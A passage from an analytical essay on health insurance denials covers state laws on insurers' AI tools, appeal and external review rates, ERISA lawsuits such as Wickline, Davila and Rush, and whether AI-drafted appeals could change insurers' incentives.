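No studies yet appear to have examined whether the AI laws have reduced wrongful denials, although California's has been in force for nearly two years. Because the laws start at different times, researchers could compare how insurers' decisions changed in each state after its law took effect with decisions in states where no such law was in force. Washington's law took effect in June 2026, Iowa's in July and Alabama's in October, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah follow in January 2027.

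Researchers should compare members of self-insured plans, which the laws do not cover, with members of covered plans in the same states, and should also compare across states. The two groups within a state see the same doctors, which makes them useful to compare, but experience from the 1990s suggests that this comparison alone could mislead. If an insurer changes its process for everyone to avoid running two systems, both groups will improve together, and the comparison will wrongly suggest that the law had no effect.

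Researchers should also measure wrongful denials, which would require independent doctors to reread the files. A satisfaction survey would probably find nothing again, and a fall in total denials could mean that insurers were paying for more waste. If 13% of denials were wrongful before a law, as in the Inspector General's sample of Medicare Advantage plans, rereading about 590 files from before the law and 590 from after would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. At half an hour per file and $150 an hour, that would cost about $88,500. Adding a comparison state would roughly double the cost, and the researchers would need more files from each state to be equally sure of the result.

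The files would also show whether insurers had changed the reasons they gave for denials. If denials for medical necessity fall after a law takes effect, and denials for contract exclusions or missing documents rise by about as much, the law will mainly have changed the reasons insurers state in their letters.

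## Appeals, independent reviewers and lawsuits

Regulators judge an insurer's denials in bulk, often a year or more later. A patient can challenge a single denial while the treatment might still help, by appealing to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. Once the patient has been harmed, a lawsuit may be the only option left.

### Appeals to the insurer

In Medicare Advantage, patients appeal few denials, but most appeals succeed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

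In Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, appeals are much rarer and usually fail. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied in-network claims. Members appealed at least 263,000 of them, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld their decision 66% of the time.

These overturn rates don't show that Medicare Advantage insurers make more mistakes than marketplace insurers. The marketplace figures cover refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave. A doctor's letter can lead an insurer to approve a request that lacked an X-ray report, but it does little for a duplicate claim or a service the contract excludes.

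Appeal rates and success rates also vary widely among Medicare Advantage insurers. In 2024, 95.5% of appeals against Centene's denials succeeded, compared with 51% at Kaiser. Members of CVS plans appealed 19.9% of denials, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group.

### What a lost appeal costs the insurer

An insurer that loses an appeal pays what it would have paid if it had approved the request, plus the cost of handling the appeal. Suppose it denies 1,000 requests for a $2,000 service, and each appeal costs $200 to handle. Approving all the requests would have cost $2 million.

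| Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | What the insurer still saves |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 80.7% | $1,791,000 |
| 11.5% | 100% | $1,747,000 |
| 50% | 80.7% | $1,093,000 |
| 100% | 80.7% | $186,000 |

At the actual Medicare Advantage rates, the insurer keeps about 90% of the money. Losing every appeal would hardly change that, because so few patients appeal. The insurer has a strong reason to avoid bad denials only if most patients challenge them.

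### How easy appeals lower the overturn rate

Suppose two insurers each deny 1,000 requests, 130 of them wrongfully, and appeals reverse every wrongful denial and no correct one. Appealing to the first insurer takes hours, so doctors appeal only the clearest cases, 50 wrongful denials and 5 correct ones. Its overturn rate is 91%. The second insurer accepts appeals with one click, and doctors appeal 120 wrongful denials and 280 correct ones, so its overturn rate is 30%. Both insurers made the same number of mistakes, and their overturn rates differ only because one made appealing easier. The easier process also led the second insurer to correct 120 of its mistakes, while the first corrected 50.

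Something similar may explain why traditional Medicare lost only 28.7% of prior authorization appeals in 2022, although it denied 27.6% of requests, nearly four times the Medicare Advantage rate. But traditional Medicare reviews only a few services, chosen mostly because of overuse, so more of its denials may have been right.

Appeals would leave many wrongful Medicare Advantage denials uncorrected even if every reversal corrected one. At the 13% error rate that the Inspector General found in 2019, insurers would have made about 530,000 wrongful denials in 2024. Subtracting all 380,000 reversals leaves about 150,000. KFF notes that some reversals may happen because the first request lacked documents, so the true number is probably higher.

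### Independent reviewers

External review takes the decision away from the company that saves money by refusing coverage. Texas began offering it in November 1997, and California Healthline's *TEXAS* reported soon afterward that only nine states gave patients this right. Most states had adopted it by 2003.

Early decisions by independent reviewers in Texas and Maryland were close to evenly split between patients and insurers. Texas reviewers overturned six of the first 14 denials. By July 2001 they had decided 1,349 cases, 50% for the patient, 42% for the insurer and 8% partly for each, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Texas, Others Tackle Managed Care Complaints Via Appeals, Not Lawsuits* (2001). In California, HMOs won 65% of the first 200 disputes.

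In 2024, about 73% of California patients who asked for an independent medical review, the state's name for external review, got the care they wanted, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report*. In some of these cases, the plan may have approved the care before a reviewer ruled. The department closed 5,204 reviews and oversees coverage for 30.2 million people, or roughly one review for every 5,800 members.

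California also has an independent review program for injured workers, which issued 152,351 decisions in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026). That is 29 times as many as the health plan program issued. Reviewers overturned only about a tenth of the denials, according to Insurance Journal's *California Independent Medical Review Overturns 10.2% of Treatment Requests* (2026).

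Workers' compensation has its own treatment rules, so its reviewers may uphold denials that the health plan reviewers would reverse. But differences in which denials get contested probably explain some of the gap. CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, from a research group for workers' compensation insurers and employers, points to high-volume providers as a driver of disputes. A medical office that routinely contests denials will send in many weak cases, whereas a patient who has to discover the process alone probably won't appeal without a strong case.

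In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of marketplace members knew they had a right to external review. When members lost an internal appeal in 2024, they took the case to an outside reviewer just 4% of the time.

### Whether insurers change their rules after losing

An insurer that loses a review has to pay for that patient's care, but keeping the rule behind the denial is cheaper than changing it. If the insurer changed the rule, it would also have to pay for everyone else in the same position, including the large majority who would never have appealed.

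California's record on Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, suggests that some insurers kept denying treatment after losing similar appeals. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, reports that more than 80% of appealed denials of the drug in the state's commercial plans were reversed. An insurer that learned from its first few losses should have stopped denying the drug to similar patients. But the figure combines several insurers, and many of the cases may have come before they had time to change their policies.

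Connie Barron, whom Pew Charitable Trusts interviewed about the Texas program, thought external review made plans "a little more cautious" because they knew someone would check the facts, but she offered no measurements. California publishes a summary of every decision, so researchers could test her claim there by checking whether an insurer keeps losing over the same treatment.

A California bill, SB 363, would give insurers a stronger reason to change by fining plans that have at least 10 independent reviews in a year and lose more than half of them, according to CalMatters. Regulators would also have to count denials that a plan reverses after the patient asks for a review, so a plan could not hide its mistakes by conceding early. The state Senate passed the bill in May 2025, but an Assembly committee postponed its hearing that August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB363*.

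Overturn rates depend heavily on who appeals, so under the 50% threshold, a plan whose members appeal only strong cases could pay fines despite making few mistakes. A fine for each denial that a reviewer finds unjustified would avoid this.

### Suing the reviewer

Lois Wickline, a patient in California's Medicaid program, brought the first reported lawsuit over a refusal of this kind. After her surgery, her doctors asked for eight more days in hospital and the program approved four. When the four days ran out, the doctors thought another request would be futile and sent her home. She developed complications and lost her right leg.

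A jury found for Wickline, but a state appeals court reversed the verdict in 1986. It held that her doctors had decided to discharge her and that the discharge had met professional standards. Agrawal and Hall (2003), in *What If You Could Sue Your HMO?*, explain that the court left open the possibility of suing payers over defects in "the design or implementation" of their cost controls. The court also warned that doctors who accept a payer's refusal without protest remain responsible for the harm.

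The ruling therefore gave doctors a reason to fight denials but gave payers little reason to avoid issuing them. It relied on the distinction between denying care and denying payment, which Linda Peeno had also used to ease her conscience at Humana. By 2003, health plans were stating on their websites, and in at least one case on membership cards, that doctors alone decide on treatment.

In *Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California* (1990), another California appeals court moved some of the legal risk back to the reviewer. A psychiatric patient's policy covered 30 days in hospital, and his doctor wanted him to stay the full 30. A utilization review firm refused to extend the stay, and the patient killed himself after leaving. The court allowed the case to go to trial, holding that the firm could be liable if its refusal was a "substantial factor" in his death, even though a doctor had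 discharged him.

After *Wilson*, a reviewer could no longer assume that only the doctor would be held liable. But the case was unusual, because the insurance contract apparently didn't authorize utilization review by an outside firm. Other insurers could authorize it by adding a sentence to their contracts.

### What patients can recover under ERISA

Neither ruling did much to help people insured through a private employer. Under ERISA, they can sue for the benefit the plan owed them, but not for punitive damages or for the injury the denial caused. Agrawal and Hall put the number of Americans in such plans at 137 million.

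In *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that ERISA displaced the parents' wrongful death claim under state law. Florence Corcoran's doctor had wanted her in hospital for the last weeks of a high-risk pregnancy. United approved ten hours a day of home nursing instead, and the fetus died while the nurse was off duty.

Making an insurer pay the benefit it already owed is a weak deterrent for the same reason that a lost appeal is. Unless every patient with a good claim sues and wins, the insurer comes out ahead on average. To remove that gain, a successful patient would have to recover extra damages of

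**cost of the benefit × (1 − p) / p**

where *p* is the chance that a wrongly denied patient wins in court. If one in ten does, a $50,000 operation calls for $450,000 in damages on top of the operation itself. With no damages, the insurer can expect to save $45,000 by refusing, before legal costs. Courts can order it to pay the patient's lawyers, which helps, but the fees from one case in ten would rarely make up the difference.

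The most harmful denials can be the cheapest for the insurer. If a patient dies before getting an operation the insurer denied, the family may have no bill to recover and therefore nothing to sue for under ERISA.

### Bonuses and independent review at the Supreme Court

*Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) addressed whether patients could use ERISA to challenge bonuses that reward doctors for spending less. The doctors at Cynthia Herdrich's HMO owned it and shared any money left at the end of the year. One of them, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass in Herdrich's abdomen but had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility the group ran. Herdrich's appendix burst before the appointment.

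Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that the bonus scheme violated the duty of loyalty that ERISA imposes on people who run benefit plans. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that every HMO gives doctors some incentive to limit care and that Congress had chosen to promote HMOs. Insurers could keep paying such bonuses without fear of this kind of suit, but doctors who responded to the bonuses could still be sued for malpractice.

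Two years later, *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* held that states could require external review. Debra Moran's HMO refused to pay for an unconventional shoulder operation by a surgeon outside its network. She had it anyway, for nearly $95,000, and an independent reviewer appointed under Illinois law decided that it had been necessary. The HMO argued that ERISA displaced the Illinois law, but the Court upheld the law five to four because it regulated insurance.

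The ruling let states require insurers to follow an independent doctor's decision, although it did not apply to self-insured employers. It made individual denials easier to reverse but added no penalty for issuing them.

### Texas's right to sue

In 1997, Texas became the first state to pass a law specifically letting patients sue their health plans. The Texas Department of Insurance summarizes the law's main requirement as a duty to use "ordinary care" in treatment decisions. Governor George W. Bush feared a flood of lawsuits and let the bill become law without signing it after legislators added independent review.

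The expected flood of lawsuits did not occur. Patients had filed only five suits after two years, according to California Healthline's *RIGHT-TO-SUE*. By July 2001 the total was about a dozen, according to lawyers interviewed by Agrawal and Hall, or 17, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Using the higher count, there had been about 80 independent reviews for every lawsuit. The first jury to reach a verdict cleared the HMO, and the second ordered Cigna to pay $13 million over the early discharge of a nursing home patient who died.

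Agrawal and Hall's 84 interviews, with lawyers, health plan managers and others across several states, help explain why there were so few suits. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings pay the costs of a case themselves, and a suit against an insurer needs a second set of experts and can take years. Suing the doctor or the hospital was easier. The most active lawyer for patients in Texas turned down about 20 cases for each one he took. Some patients had no denial to sue over, because their doctors had never requested treatment they expected the plan to refuse.

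External review probably prevented some suits by settling disputes before anyone got hurt. Barron said that in nearly all the suits, the patient had not used external review, sometimes because the plan had failed to offer it. She thought plans needed the threat of a lawsuit before they would send patients to review. If so, the law may have influenced plans even in cases where no one sued.

Uncertainty about whether the law would survive also discouraged lawyers. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Texas HMO Liability Law Is Not a Proven Model* says opponents immediately challenged it in federal court. In 1998 a judge essentially upheld the right to sue and struck down the independent review provisions. The Supreme Court later did nearly the opposite. It upheld external review in *Rush* and then, in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), rejected the right to sue for people in employer plans.

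*Davila* combined two Texas cases. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for arthritis pain, but Aetna wanted him to try a cheaper drug first, and he had a severe reaction to it. Ruby Calad's doctor wanted her to stay in hospital after a hysterectomy. A Cigna nurse decided one day was enough, and Calad returned to the emergency room with complications.

The Court ruled unanimously that ERISA displaced both claims. It said the patients could have paid for the care themselves and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge to order coverage. Neither option is realistic for most people who have just had surgery. *Pegram* did not help the patients, because that case involved doctors who were treating the patient, while Aetna and Cigna had only decided what to cover.

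After *Davila*, an insurer whose careless coverage decision injured a member of an employer plan owed no more than the benefit it had denied. Patients can still bring state claims if they buy their own insurance or work for a state or local government. Medicare law also limits state claims, which is why the Lokken case against UnitedHealth rests mainly on what the company promised in its plan documents.

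### The case against more liability

Opponents of liability feared that insurers would approve useless care to avoid lawsuits, which would raise everyone's premiums. According to California Healthline, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar federal law would raise premiums by 1.2%, while the consulting firm Barents Group said the increase could reach 8.6% and cause 1.8 million people to lose their coverage. On an annual family premium of $27,000, those increases would be about $320 and $2,300.

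Early figures from Texas fit the lower forecast better. HMOs' medical spending per member rose 0.7% after the law took effect, compared with 4.5% in the six months before. But the comparison covered a short period and had no control group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Texas offers insight on health-care quandary* reported that some observers thought it was far too early to draw conclusions.

The best evidence for defensive approvals comes from breast cancer treatment. In the 1990s many patients wanted high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant, which insurers considered experimental. In 1993 a California jury ordered Health Net to pay $89 million, including $77 million in punitive damages, for refusing to cover it for Nelene Fox, who had died. Fear of juries led insurers to pay for this harsh treatment. Clinical trials later persuaded most experts that it didn't work, but in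 2002 many plans were still reluctant to refuse it.

The punitive award in *Fox* is also hard to justify as deterrence. Under the formula above, $77 million would be the right amount for a $77,000 treatment only if one wrongful denial in a thousand led to a successful suit. Vioxx is also an awkward example for supporters of liability. Its maker withdrew it three months after *Davila* because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so Aetna had a respectable reason to prefer an older drug, even though that drug hurt Davila.

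Agrawal and Hall's interviews suggest liability had moderate effects. Most interviewees did not think it was a main influence on how plans managed care, although they were more divided about utilization review. One plan that had lost a major verdict said its nurses "approve everything now." Others said they consulted outside experts more often or took deadlines more seriously, which sounds like the kind of caution liability should produce.

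Nearly all the plans said they used the same coverage criteria for people who could sue under state law and people who could not. Lawsuits may have had little effect on the criteria, or the plans may have applied their more cautious approach to everyone. Because the insurers and lawyers were describing their own conduct, the interviews are better evidence of the range of responses than of how common each was.

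Agrawal and Hall favored a compromise that would compensate injured patients without awards large enough to bankrupt an insurer. That seems about right, because an insurer can plan for damages that match the harm, but several managers said they could do little about verdicts that "come out of the blue."

### Suing over the software

Jennifer Oliva's proposal to regulate coverage algorithms as products is partly meant to get around this history. It relies on a limit in ERISA, which displaces state laws that relate to employee benefit plans but not general laws that only happen to affect them. States regulate pharmacies and tax insurers, for example, even though doing so affects employer plans.

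Her model law, the Algorithm Validation Act, would let patients sue the software vendor, which might restore some of the deterrence that *Davila* removed. A vendor that had to compensate injured patients would have a reason to test its product on more than an insurer's old decisions. The law would also require that enough be disclosed about the algorithm for patients to use in their appeals.

*Davila* is still a serious obstacle, because the Court held that the patients' claims did not rest on a legal duty independent of their benefit plans. A duty to sell only validated software is easier to defend as independent, because a vendor could break it without denying anyone care. But a patient who sues for damages will usually have been hurt by a denial of benefits, so a court might treat the suit as an attempt to get around ERISA. Orders and fines from a state regulator would be less open to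 this objection than patients' suits.

According to Monahan, Oliva argues that the law would reach Medicare Advantage even if courts refused to apply it to self-insured employers. That looks optimistic, since most of the state-law claims in the Lokken case have already failed because of federal Medicare law.

### Whether AI-written appeals could change the incentive

If insurers profit from bad denials because so few patients appeal, software that drafts an appeal in minutes could matter more than a new right to sue. National figures show no such effect so far. In Medicare Advantage, 11.7% of denials were appealed in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 and 2026 figures will be a better test.

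Knowing which denials are worth appealing would also help patients. Gartner trained models on external review decisions from New York and California to forecast whether a patient would win an appeal. The models use only information a patient could have before appealing, and one possible output is that the description is too vague for a forecast. A patient who learns that reviewers usually reverse a certain kind of denial may be more willing to appeal.

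If more patients appealed, a smaller share of appeals would probably succeed, because patients with strong cases are already more likely to appeal. Suppose patients appealed half of the 1,000 denials in the earlier example, and only 30% of the additional appeals succeeded. The insurer would reverse about 208 denials instead of 93, and its savings would fall from $1.79 million to $1.48 million. That would help 115 more patients, but the insurer would still keep about three-quarters of the money. It could recover some of the rest by automating its replies.

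External review is harder for an insurer to automate, because the insurer doesn't control the reviewer and generally has to pay for the review even if it wins. If marketplace members took half of their lost appeals to an outside reviewer, there would be about 83,000 cases a year instead of roughly 6,000. California's workers' compensation program alone handles more than that, and decides cases an average of six to seven days after receiving the records, according to Insurance Journal. A large increase is therefore feasible, although it would cost money and many of the new cases would be weak.

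AI-written appeals would do more if insurers were also fined for reversed denials. At today's appeal rate, the fine would have to be about $19,300 per reversal to make the denials in the example unprofitable. If patients appealed half of them, about $7,100 would be enough. Insurers shouldn't have to pay the fine when a doctor left out the crucial document, so a reviewer would need to decide whether the original file already justified the care.
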